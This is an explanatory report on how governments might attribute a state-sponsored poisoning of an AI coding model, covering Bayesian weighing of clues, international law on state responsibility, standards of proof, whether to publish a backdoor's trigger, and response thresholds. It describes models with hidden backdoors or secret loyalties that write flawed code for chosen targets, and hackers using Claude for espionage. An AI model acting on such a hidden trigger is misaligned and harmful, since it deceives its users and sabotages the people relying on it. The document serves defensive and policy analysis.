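Here H is an explanation and E is a clue. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all four explanations. The result, P(H | E), is the probability of the explanation given the clue, and it becomes the prior for the next clue.

For the trigger, multiplying across gives 0.27 for State A, 0.09 for State B, 0.18 for the insider and 0.02 for an accident. These add up to 0.56, so State A's share is 0.27 ÷ 0.56, or about 48%. The investigators then repeat the calculation with the other two clues.

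| Explanation | At the start | After the trigger | After the behaviour favouring A | After the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | 48% | 65% | 88% |
| State B posing as A | 10% | 16% | 22% | 12% |
| Private insider | 20% | 32% | 11% | under 1% |
| Accident | 40% | 4% | 2% | under 1% |

In the directive's terms, the case against A goes from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", then "likely", then "very likely".

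The second clue raised A's probability from 48% to 65% and B's from 16% to 22%, while making the insider and accident explanations less likely. It does not help distinguish A from B. The odds remain 3 to 1 in favour of A, because a state posing as A would be just as likely as A to make the model favour A.

Only the infrastructure evidence distinguishes the two states. The investigators thought A would leave such an overlap half the time and that B would manage to fake one a fifth of the time. The overlap was therefore 2.5 times as probable if A was responsible as if B was, which raised the odds in favor of A to 7.5 to 1.

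Now suppose the investigators learn that the hosting company rents servers to anyone, and that security firms published A's old addresses years ago. B could easily have copied A's infrastructure, so this clue is now as likely if B did it as if A did, and B's likelihood rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability of A falls to about 75%, from "very likely" to "likely", and the probability of B rises to about 25%, which returns the odds to 3 to 1. None of the three clues now helps distinguish A from B, so the investigators' preference for A comes entirely from the priors.

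### Counting the same clue twice

Suppose two security firms each report the overlap with A's servers. If the investigators treat the reports as independent evidence and multiply by the infrastructure likelihoods twice, the probability that A was responsible rises from 88% to 95%. But if both firms bought the same list of addresses from one supplier, the second report adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 88%.

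Clues can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. For two clues, the correct calculation is:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

The last term is the probability of the second clue given that the explanation is true *and* the first clue has turned up. An intelligence service that has made a model favour A has probably thought about servers too. The investigators should therefore estimate how often B would use A's infrastructure in an operation where it had already built a model to implicate A, rather than how often B uses it in general. That probability may well be higher than 0.2.

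The infrastructure clue also depends on an earlier judgment that those servers belonged to A. If that judgment was wrong and they belonged to B, the strongest evidence against A is actually evidence against B.

### Leaving out an explanation

If the investigators had never considered that State B might be posing as A, the same three clues would have led them to put A at 99%, or "almost certain". Learning that anyone could rent the servers would barely have lowered their confidence, because their table would have had no row for a state that might exploit this. The calculation divides all the probability among the listed explanations, however bad the list is. This is perhaps the best argument for ODNI's requirement that analysts assess plausible alternatives.

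The four explanations in the invented case aren't complete either. "State A" could mean that A's government ordered the compromise, or that a private group in A carried it out without orders, using servers it also uses for government work. Either would leave the same clues. If the investigators split A's prior of 0.3 into 0.2 for the government and 0.1 for the group, the government's probability ends at 58% and the group's at 29%. The compromise still very likely came from A, but it is only likely that A's government sponsored it.

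*Honing Cyber Attribution* addresses this problem for ordinary cyberattacks. It offers a way to estimate how inclined a state is to delegate attacks to outsiders, and to use that estimate to correct technical methods that attribute too many attacks to states. Investigators could use a similar method to decide how to split the prior.

### Priors that come from old quarrels

The investigators gave state A a prior probability three times as high as state B's. They may have had good reasons, such as A's record of similar operations, or they may be biased because they work for a government that has been on bad terms with A for decades.

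Suppose a second team, from a country that trusts A and distrusts B, swaps the two priors but accepts every likelihood in the original table. It ends up with 45% for A and 54% for B. If B can copy the infrastructure easily, the second team puts B at 75%, the same probability the first team gives A, even though both teams can honestly claim to have followed the evidence.

A prior based on past public attributions depends on which cases a government makes public. The Congressional Research Service lists 44 campaigns that the US government attributed to states between 2012 and 2024, and 33 that it attributed to criminals, which would suggest a prior of about 57% for a state. The list includes only attacks on American targets that the government chose to attribute publicly, releasing some of its evidence. It leaves out unsolved attacks and those that officials kept quiet about. If analysts take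 their priors from such a list, each accusation against a country makes the next one easier to support, even if the first was wrong.

Political pressure can also affect the priors without anyone falsifying evidence. ODNI requires analysts to keep their judgements free of policy preferences and provides an ombudsman for complaints. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to keep silent. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports critics' view that the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after the 11 September 2001 attacks. If these critics are right, an analyst might hesitate to give a politically unwelcome explanation a prior of even 0.1.

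One partial remedy is to report the strength of the evidence separately from the priors. The first team could write that the infrastructure evidence is 2.5 times as probable if A did it as if B did. The second team could accept that ratio and combine it with its own priors. The teams would still disagree about A, but they would know that the disagreement came from their priors.

### Invented precision

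The final probability for State A works out to 87.6%, but none of those digits is very reliable because the investigators made up the inputs.

They can see how much this matters by trying other reasonable inputs. If B's prior is between 0.05 and 0.2, with the prior for an accident making up the difference, and B's chance of faking the overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5, then A's probability is between about 60% and 96%. That range covers three of the directive's terms. If the investigators give equal weight to 0.2 and 0.5 as B's chance of faking the overlap, A's probability is 81%. That is just inside "very likely", and a slightly higher estimate of B's chance of faking the overlap would make it "likely".

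A range this wide also limits how much confidence the investigators can state. They can't claim high confidence under the 2018 guide, because the conclusion depends heavily on one untested assumption about servers and B remains a viable alternative. Even "moderate" would be generous, because the evidence as a whole might clearly point to a deliberate act but wouldn't clearly and convincingly point to A.

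### Whether to use numbers at all

The National Intelligence University researchers report a complaint that even the three confidence levels give a false sense of precision, because they use a statistical tool outside statistics. The complaint applies even more to the table above. Nobody can look up how often states poison coding models, or how often their rivals pose as them, the way statisticians can estimate a medical test's error rate by trying it on thousands of patients. A minister who hears "88%" may take it for a measurement and remember it after forgetting the assumptions behind it.

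An analyst could also adjust the inputs until the answer suits the people who asked for it, and changing one input from 0.2 to 0.1 attracts less attention than changing a conclusion.

The case for using numbers is that analysts have to make these assumptions anyway, and numbers make them easier to challenge. Someone who writes "very likely" has already judged whether B could have used A's servers, perhaps without noticing, and in prose that judgment might never be discussed. If the table lists it as 0.2, a colleague who knows the hosting business can object that it should be 0.5, and everyone can see how the conclusion changes.

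In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It dropped the experiment, though some of its later products still gave odds as chances out of ten. The directive's terms also stand for percentages, so analysts have to think in numbers to use them properly.

The argument for using numbers seems stronger inside the investigation than in the final report. If two teams work separately, each should write down its likelihoods before calculating the result, so that it can't choose them to fit a conclusion. The teams would learn more from the likelihoods they disagree on than from the final percentage. The report to the president could then give a term from the directive, the range of results and the assumption that matters most.

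For the invented case, the report might state that State A is likely to have compromised the model. A second sentence would say that confidence in this judgement is low because it assumes that no other state could have used A's servers. ODNI also requires analysts to explain what would follow if such an assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, what new information would change the judgement. Here, that information would be the hosting company's customer records for the months before the poisoning. If they show that the operator's account was paying for A's servers long before their addresses became public, copying becomes a poor explanation and the probability that A was responsible should rise. If a new customer rented the servers a week before the poisoned files appeared, the investigators should take State B more seriously. Even then, how sure the president needs to be before acting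 depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

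## Accusing a state: legal tests and public proof

The analysts have given the president a factual finding that State A is likely to have compromised the coding model. Lawyers still have to work out whether international law treats the operator's acts as A's own, and whether those acts broke a rule that binds A. The president then has to decide whether to say anything in public. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) calls these three steps technical, legal and political attribution. A government may know who poisoned the data but find that no law forbade it, or have a strong legal case but keep quiet to protect an informant.

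### When an act counts as a state's

Lawyers usually start with the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state has committed a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Three other articles matter most for a compromised model:

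- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies.
- Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Lawyers have argued most about the word "control". In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold it responsible for everything they did. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for all the contras' conduct, because general dependence and support were not enough. This test, called effective control, requires the state to control the particular operation in which the violation occurs. Chen and colleagues describe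 that as control of the operation from start to end, including the power to make it fail.

In the *Tadić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, called overall control. A state meets this test if it supports an organised armed group, for example with money or equipment, and helps to plan its operations. Some lawyers want to apply the test to hacking, since states often distance themselves from their hackers to avoid responsibility. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to call that the law, and add that many hacker groups are too loosely organised to qualify.

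Investigators may not have to prove control. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. If so, one message from the state ordering the engineer to add the 300 examples would be enough.

### An officer, a contractor and a volunteer

If one of A's intelligence officers poisoned the data, Article 4 applies even if the officer's superiors had forbidden the operation, because Article 7 holds a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority while acting in their official capacity. The conduct would be private if, for example, the officer acted from home to profit from a fall in the developer's share price. Investigators therefore need to know whose equipment, money and cover the officer used.

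A contractor's actions are harder to attribute to A. If A's law gives the firm some of the government's own powers, such as running national cyber defence, Article 5 applies, and A is responsible for the firm's actions even when the firm disobeys. Otherwise the accuser usually has to rely on Article 8. Chen and colleagues give an example of effective control in which a state secretly hires a software company to embed malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work, and makes sure the program reaches its targets. If the program were an AI model, this would be a training-time compromise.

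But suppose A hired the firm to write web pages that would make models speak well of A, and the firm's staff added the security flaws on their own initiative. The flaws would go beyond A's instructions, so A wouldn't be responsible for them under Article 8 unless it directed or controlled that part of the work. A single message from A specifying the flaw would therefore be stronger evidence for the accuser than years of payment records.

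If a patriotic volunteer in A poisoned some web pages after hearing a minister complain about foreign AI, A wouldn't be legally responsible. According to Chen and colleagues, encouragement, shelter, funding and even tools are not enough under Article 8. Article 11 wouldn't apply either if the minister merely praised the volunteer, because A would have to identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it, clearly and at the highest level of government. Some experts think a state might also accept responsibility for a private operation by using its own cyber forces to protect the operation from attempts to stop it.

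Benefiting from the conduct doesn't make a state responsible for it either. State A could know that a model was secretly loyal to it and benefit from the contracts that followed, yet still not be responsible for the compromise.

Once someone tells A about the pages, it may still have to act. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), experts from 25 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A state warned of such acts should take reasonable steps to investigate and stop them. The experts presented this as a voluntary norm, but the European members of Chen's team consider it a legal duty to stop ongoing wrongful operations. Washington could ask A to take down the poisoned pages without first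 proving who wrote them.

Officials often use "responsible" more loosely than lawyers do. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces Jason Healey's ten-step scale, which runs from operations a state forbids and helps to stop to those its own forces carry out alongside outside hackers. One of the lower steps is "state-ignored", meaning that a government knows about an operation and won't act. The September 2026 accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness" comes closest to that step. The accusation might support a diplomatic complaint, but awareness alone would not make the copying China's act under Article 8.

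### Which rule an unused backdoor would break

If investigators prove that a state's officers planted a backdoor and that nobody ever used it, the accuser still has to name an obligation that the state breached. No treaty appears to deal specifically with sabotaging another country's AI models.

The ban on the use of force is a poor fit for a backdoor that has never operated, because it has not damaged anything or hurt anyone. The ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs is also a poor fit. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the core of unlawful intervention, and an unused backdoor has not coerced anyone. A secret loyalty that steered a ministry's decisions would fit this second ban better, although deceiving a government is not obviously the same as coercing it.

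That leaves sovereignty, on which governments disagree. The UN experts agreed in 2021 that sovereignty applies to states' cyber activities, but not on what would violate it. Several positions are on record:

- Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that current law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervention. On this view an unused backdoor probably breaks no rule.
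- France's defence ministry took nearly the opposite view in 2019. It regards a state's cyberattack on French systems, or one with effects on French territory, as a breach of sovereignty.
- The African Union said in 2024 that it is unlawful for one state to enter computer systems on another's territory without authorisation, whether or not it does any damage.
- Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to international law on cyber operations, looked for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with a government's essential functions.

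The result may therefore depend on how the poisoned data arrived. If A's officers broke into the developer's network to add it, the break-in itself meets the African Union's test. If they published it on their own website and the developer's scraper collected it, they entered nobody's system, and the accuser would have to rely on the data's effects, such as the cost of withdrawing and retraining the model. A might reply that the developer chose to withdraw a model that was working normally, but that seems weak, because customers didn't know they were getting a model with a backdoor.

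A might also call the operation espionage. Egloff and Smeets note that every country outlaws espionage, while international law largely doesn't address whether states may spy in peacetime. An accuser with its own large intelligence service can't easily object to spying in principle. Egloff and Smeets mention that the NSA gained deep access to the networks of the United Nations.

The best answer to this defence is that a compromised model does more than leak information. It can put the same weakness into the software of thousands of customers whom A has no interest in spying on, and anyone who discovers the weakness can use it for sabotage as well as theft. The *Tallinn Manual* holds that spying isn't unlawful in itself but that the method may be. An accuser can therefore condemn the backdoor without condemning all espionage, though it still faces the disagreement about sovereignty.

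It also matters whether the breach has ended. Under Article 14, some breaches are complete when the act is done, even if its effects last, while others continue for as long as the conduct does. If planting the backdoor was a completed act, A can argue that the breach ended years ago. If leaving the backdoor in place is a continuing breach, the accuser can demand that A reveal the trigger and help undo the damage.

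It would be easier to accuse A of breaking a norm than of breaking the law. The 2021 report says states should prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions", and its guidance mentions backdoors. The experts were writing about technology products in general, but a model sold to customers seems to fit. The norm is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself justify a response that would otherwise be illegal. But the experts from China, Russia and the United States all accepted the wording, which would make it awkward for any of those governments to defend a backdoor in principle.

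### What an accuser has to show

In 2015 an earlier group of UN experts wrote that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The 2021 group repeated this and added that invoking a state's responsibility involves complex technical, legal and political considerations. Both groups wrote that tracing an activity to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A poisoned web page on a server in state A would therefore be weak evidence that A was responsible for the compromise.

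The experts wrote that accusations "should" be substantiated, which is weaker than their statement in the same paragraph that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts. They didn't specify how much evidence an accusation needs, or whether the accuser has to show it to the public, the accused state or anyone else.

Eichensehr (2020) proposed that a state that publicly accuses another should be legally required to release enough evidence for outsiders to cross-check the claim. She wrote that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking such evidentiary standards. Five years later, Chen and colleagues found that none of the countries that had published a position thought the law required them to disclose their evidence. Russia has come closest to that view, by urging states not to blame one another publicly without supplying technical evidence. Germany accepts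 that explaining an accusation makes it more legitimate, but treats this as a matter of policy rather than law.

In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary talks on cyber security with a permanent forum, which could consider whether states must disclose their evidence when they accuse another state. No binding rule on disclosure appears to have emerged since.

Part of the case against A would meet Eichensehr's standard fairly easily. Outsiders who had the weights could rerun the tests and see whether the model writes worse code for the US government. But they couldn't check the bank records and intercepts that connect the engineer to A, which the government would least like to release. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", which allows governments to withhold some information if they explain their reasoning. This standard is more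 realistic, but it lets the government decide what is reasonable.

Some lawyers would shift the burden of proof to the state from whose systems an attack came, since it can see evidence that the victim can't. The same argument would apply if someone found a backdoor in an open-weight model from a company in state A, because the company would have the training records. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing law does not shift the burden. Other governments might still hold A's refusal to produce the records against it.

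The accuser may have obtained its evidence illegally. An agency that found the trigger in A's files probably hacked into A's government to get it. The Chinese members of Chen's team argue that good faith rules out basing a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence. The European members think that the accuser may have to answer for the intrusion but that the intrusion doesn't invalidate a correct attribution. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's unlawful collection of evidence in Albanian waters but relied on the evidence anyway. A rule like the one the Chinese members favor would protect the states best at hiding what they do, but without some such limit every government has an excuse to break into its rivals' networks.

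### How much proof each response needs

International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues list four in common use, from weakest to strongest: prima facie evidence (sufficient unless rebutted), a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence when allegations are exceptionally grave.

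Few cyber accusations reach an international court. Outside court, the prevailing view is that the evidence should be stronger when the planned response is more severe.

| Response | What the government needs to establish | Strength of evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security warning | The model is unsafe to use | Enough to justify the cost of switching models | Anyone who can test the model |
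| Sanctions | The people or organisations on the list were involved | Varies by country, usually below a criminal conviction | National courts, if the law allows a challenge |
| Indictment | Named people committed a crime | In the United States, probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | A grand jury, then a trial court if the accused ever appears |
| Countermeasures | The state breached an obligation it owed to the victim | No agreed threshold, but high | Other governments, and perhaps an international court |

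A warning doesn't have to name the suspected state. If the tests of the model are sound, the government can tell its agencies to stop using it while the argument about that state's role continues. There can be a practical reason to name a state, though. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that administrators fix a flaw more quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it.

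Many sanctions are unfriendly but lawful acts, like expelling diplomats, so a government can impose them without first showing that A broke international law. Egloff and Smeets ask, however, how a hacker can receive a fair trial after a government has treated the hacker as guilty by imposing sanctions. They suggest that a government planning a prosecution may have reason to delay any public accusation.

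Prosecutors who charge A's officers have to prove what those individuals did, which is not the same as proving that A is responsible under international law. Proof that a defendant was a serving officer on duty would largely establish A's responsibility, because Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. But A is unlikely to hand its officers over, so a court may never hear the evidence.

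Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting A's computer networks. Article 22 excuses them when they respond to a wrongful act. Eichensehr points out in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that a victim may use them only against the state responsible. They are also supposed to make that state stop or repair the wrong, not to punish it. If the developer has already withdrawn the model, the victim may have little left to demand except compensation and the names of any other models A has altered.

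The European members of Chen's team think international law sets no specific standard of evidence for countermeasures, so a state acts at its own risk. The Chinese members think it sets some minimum standard, though they concede nobody has defined it. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

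In the invented case, the probability that A was responsible fell to about 75% once anyone could have rented A's servers. A government could easily issue a warning on that basis. If it took countermeasures, it would run about a one-in-four risk of acting illegally against a state that had done nothing. The true risk would be higher, because the 75% includes the chance that private groups in A were behind the compromise, and A's government may not be responsible for their conduct.

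### Deciding whether to go public

Egloff and Smeets argue that a government should know what it wants from an accusation before making one. It may want to establish a norm, deter the attacker, disrupt the attacker's operations, help potential victims defend themselves, build cooperation with allies, or win credibility for its own agencies. What it needs to disclose depends on the goal. For example, it needs to publish which versions of the coding model are affected to protect other users, and can do so without naming A, but it has to name a culprit to establish that sabotaging models is unacceptable.

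Deterrence is probably the least reliable of these goals. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosure interrupted the groups' operations but did not deter similar behaviour later. Exposing a backdoor should be at least as disruptive, although the operator would still know how to plant another. A backdoor may take months to plant, and the operator can't move it to another model the way a hacker can move to a new server.

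The framework then sets out four groups of considerations that make going public easier or harder:

- **Intelligence.** How certain is the government, and what would it give away? If the main evidence is an intercept, A may close that channel. On the other hand, A's officers may reveal more as they try to work out how they were exposed.
- **Severity.** What did the operation do, and was it the kind of act the accuser also commits? A loyalty that influenced an election would make a better test case for a new norm than flaws that only let A read files.
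- **Geopolitics.** How will the accusation affect relations with A, and is this the moment? The United States unsealed its 2014 charges against five Chinese officers during preparations for a presidential summit, which pushed cyber security up the agenda.
- **What follows.** Will allies join in, and does the government have a next step if A denies everything? Joint statements carry more weight but take longer to arrange.

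On 13 April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The men were in a car full of hacking equipment near its headquarters. In October the Dutch government held a press conference at which it displayed the men's passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their agency's barracks to a Moscow airport. This gave away very little, since the Russians already knew how the Dutch had caught them.

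Egloff and Smeets think a similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the Russian agency. The case against A looks more like that hypothetical, because the 300 examples are safe to show but don't implicate A, and the evidence that does probably comes from secret sources.

The framework doesn't settle whether a government should go public, and Egloff and Smeets don't claim that it does. A government could work through every consideration and still have to choose between protecting an informant and warning its allies. It could also tell A privately what it knows, which keeps the option of going public later but gives A time to destroy evidence. Publicity may also encourage imitators. Some observers think Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because it saw how much attention Russia's operations received in the United States.

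### RAND's body without governments

Davis and colleagues proposed that a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, rather than governments, judge who is responsible for a cyberattack. It would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes around the world. A victim would ask the consortium to investigate and give a team, usually of fewer than ten people, access to its systems. Other members would look for flaws in the team's conclusions. The consortium would then publish its findings, evidence and level of confidence, along with any dissenting opinions, and leave punishment to others.

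Davis and colleagues would let states volunteer information to the consortium but not join it, because governments often won't show their evidence, accuse one another for political purposes, and would try to keep the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. Microsoft sponsored the research, but its own proposal, like one from the Atlantic Council, would have included states. The Internet Governance Project compared the reasons for excluding governments to the reasons for keeping them from running the internet's technical institutions.

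A consortium that excludes governments also lacks their intelligence. Davis and colleagues concede this, and say the consortium should announce when it cannot resolve a case. That may be most cases involving a compromised model, because linking an operator to a sponsor tends to depend on intercepts, informants and bank records. The consortium could still confirm the backdoor and trace it to particular data, which would at least give A and its accuser the same facts to argue about.

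Getting access would be harder than in an ordinary intrusion. Davis and colleagues suggest Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE among the possible members, a mix that would help make the findings credible in several countries. But few American developers would let experts from Huawei examine the weights of their best model, and the people most qualified to examine it often work for competitors. Davis and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, which might be enough for server logs but probably not for weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. The isolated computer that Choi and colleagues suggested for checking training records would be better.

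Under the consortium that Davis and colleagues proposed in 2017, only a victim could start an investigation, and here the victim may be hard to identify. The developer holds the records but may be reluctant to ask for an investigation because it is embarrassed or employs the culprit. Its customers suffered the harm but can't give anyone access to the training data. Davis and colleagues would let the consortium decide who counts as a victim, which would settle who can ask for an investigation but wouldn't give the consortium access to the data. Nobody appears to have set the consortium up.

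### A company as the witness

Companies already make such accusations themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how hackers had used the company's model, Claude, to attack other organisations. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Anthropic said the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and expressed "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The case involved misuse of a model rather than a training-time compromise, but it raised the same problem of evidence.

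Critics complained that nobody else could check this. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told readers that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise (IOCs), the technical traces of an attack. The Stack quoted a consultant who objected that Anthropic had not given "a single IOC or attribution hint". Investigators usually publish such traces so that other victims can recognise the same campaign, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains.

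Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with its 2013 report on Chinese army hackers, so other firms could search their own records for matches, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's report. Mandiant published them even though it knew the hackers would abandon the exposed servers and tools and become harder to track. China still rejected the accusation, and at least one rival security executive said Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits.

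Critics were right about transparency, but publishing indicators would have proved less than the critics implied. A list of server addresses can show that two attacks are connected, but not who ordered them. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, and common tools reveal little about who used them. The evidence that pointed to China may have been in account details, prompts or payment records that only Anthropic had. Outsiders can't judge whether that evidence was strong but sensitive, or weak.

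Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because an account of hackers using Claude for advanced attacks advertises Claude's abilities as well as its dangers. That interest doesn't make the accusation false, but the company's word should count for less than that of someone with the same evidence and no commercial interest.

A developer whose own model had been compromised would be even less reliable as a source, because it would look much better if a foreign intelligence service had defeated its security than if a contractor had easily bypassed it. Before a government repeats such a company's conclusion, its own analysts should examine the underlying logs and check them against hashes that the company stored elsewhere before anyone complained.

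### Whether to publish the trigger

A backdoor's trigger is the closest thing a model has to an indicator of compromise. Publishing a server address helps defenders and is of little use to other attackers, but publishing a trigger lets anyone with access to the model both confirm that the backdoor exists and activate it.

The danger of publishing a trigger depends on who supplies it. If a certain phrase makes a coding agent run malicious software, any criminal who learns the phrase can put it on a web page that the agent might read. In the coding-model case, the trigger is a set of signs that the work is for the US government, and the victims supply those themselves. Criminals would gain less from learning this trigger, but every foreign intelligence service would know whose programs to search for the flaw. Withdrawing the model wouldn't help, because the programs it has already written would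 still be running. The agencies would need time to find and repair them before the government said anything specific.

Software companies deal with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details once a fix is available. The UN experts endorsed this approach in 2021. It works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can replace the model and then publish the trigger fairly safely, but it works badly for an open-weight model because people who have downloaded it can keep using it and may never hear of the problem.

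There may be no complete repair to wait for, as the TrojAI researchers concluded, and a filter that blocks the exact trigger phrase could miss altered versions that also work. A government that waited for certainty might never publish, and users of the model would remain exposed to anyone who already knew the phrase.

A government can get some of the benefit of publication without releasing the trigger to everyone:

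- It can give the trigger and the hashed weights to laboratories in several countries, preferably including one that A trusts, and publish what they find. Each extra laboratory makes the result more credible and a leak more likely.
- It can publish the test results and the method, such as how many programs it tested and how often each version contained the flaw, while withholding the prompts. Readers can then judge the statistics but can't repeat the tests.
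- It can publish a hash of the trigger combined with a long random string. When it later reveals both, anyone can confirm that it had that trigger on the earlier date and did not change its story. Without the random string, people could guess short phrases until one produced the same hash.

A backdoor that responds only to digitally signed inputs would be much easier to disclose. The government could publish an input that had already triggered it, and others could test that input without being able to create new ones that work.

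Full publication would be of limited help to A's accuser. Independent laboratories could confirm that the phrase makes the model write flawed code and that a clean model doesn't respond to it, but A could accept those results and still deny having paid the engineer.

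## The risks of a wrong or late attribution

If the president punishes the wrong state, an innocent government has reason to retaliate and the culprit goes unpunished. If the president waits for better evidence, the response may come too late to matter. The confidence a government needs before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### How sure a government needs to be

Suppose that a response to the compromise gains G if A is guilty and costs C if A is innocent, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that A is guilty, acting is better on average when

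pG > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (G + C)

If a wrong response does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for confidence in the attribution is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The threshold varies by response because some mistakes are easier to repair than others. The ratios below are invented.

| Response | Cost if wrong, compared with gain if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
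| Ask A privately for an explanation | A quarter | 20% |
| Accuse A in public | Twice | 67% |
| Impose sanctions on A's officials | Four times | 80% |
| Disable some of A's computer networks | Nine times | 90% |
| Use military force | 99 times | 99% |

In the invented coding-model case, the probability that A was responsible fell from 88% to 75% once anyone could have rented A's servers. On these ratios, 88% would justify sanctions but 75% only an accusation. Both figures also include private groups in A, so the probability that A's government was responsible is lower than either.

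A government may do better to wait even after its confidence passes the threshold. In the sanctions example, G is 1 and C is 4. At 88% confidence, acting now is worth 0.88 − (0.12 × 4), or 0.40 on average. If the investigators could first learn for certain who did it, the president would sanction A only if it was guilty, which is worth 0.88 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than 0.48, about half of what correct sanctions would gain. That is the most waiting could be worth, and it will usually be worth less because investigators rarely reach certainty.

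Nobody can measure C for a military strike, and the formula can't supply it, but officials can use the formula to see what they disagree about. Two advisers who both accept the 75% may still give opposite advice because one expects A to respond to a false accusation with a diplomatic protest and the other expects it to cut off trade.

### Protecting users before naming a culprit

The decision to withdraw the model depends on a different probability, the probability that the model is unsafe. If using a compromised model for another month would do 20 times as much harm as going a month without a sound one, withdrawal is justified once that probability exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The investigators in the coding-model case passed that threshold long before they had a suspect.

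A government that must keep using the model can isolate it instead. It can stop the model from running commands or reaching the internet, have people review its code, and move the most sensitive work to a model with a different lineage. It should also keep the weights and logs as evidence and inspect the programs the model has already written.

Withdrawing the model hampers the investigation because it alerts the operator that someone has found the backdoor. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave the model running and watch who exploits the flaws. That is defensible on a few decoy machines, but hard to justify while real agencies still depend on the model.

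A rival could also exploit a victim's caution. *Attribution and Operational Art* (Floyd, 2018) discusses "self-attribution", in which a state takes credit for an act it may or may not have committed. If the state tells an enemy that someone has tampered with the enemy's data, the enemy will make decisions more slowly while it looks for data it can trust. A state could likewise claim to have put a backdoor in the model a rival's army uses. If the army switched off its models after every such claim, anyone could disable them by making one, so the army needs a tested replacement and a quick way to check such claims.

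### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers and took sensitive data. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over UN weapons inspections. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq in its investigation, called Solar Sunrise, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

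The technical trace correctly showed that the traffic had passed through the Gulf. The mistake was to combine this with Iraq's obvious motive and conclude that Iraq was responsible. The crisis had raised the prior probability that it was, but had also made a wrong attribution more dangerous, because American forces were already preparing to strike.

A government could repeat this mistake when attributing the compromise of an AI model. If a military model began to misbehave during a confrontation with State A, officials would probably suspect State A before seeing any evidence. They should first ask who else could have done it, since a private individual can also poison training data.

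### SolarWinds and the Democratic National Committee

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in official Orion updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The case resembles a compromised model because the customers received the malicious code from a supplier they trusted. The main public steps were:

- **8 December 2020:** The security firm FireEye announced that hackers, apparently working for a state, had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences.
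- **13 December:** FireEye revealed the backdoor in Orion. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products or switch them off.
- **5 January 2021:** The FBI, CISA, ODNI and the NSA called the operation "likely Russian in origin".
- **15 April:** The White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It also announced sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, partly in response to other Russian conduct.

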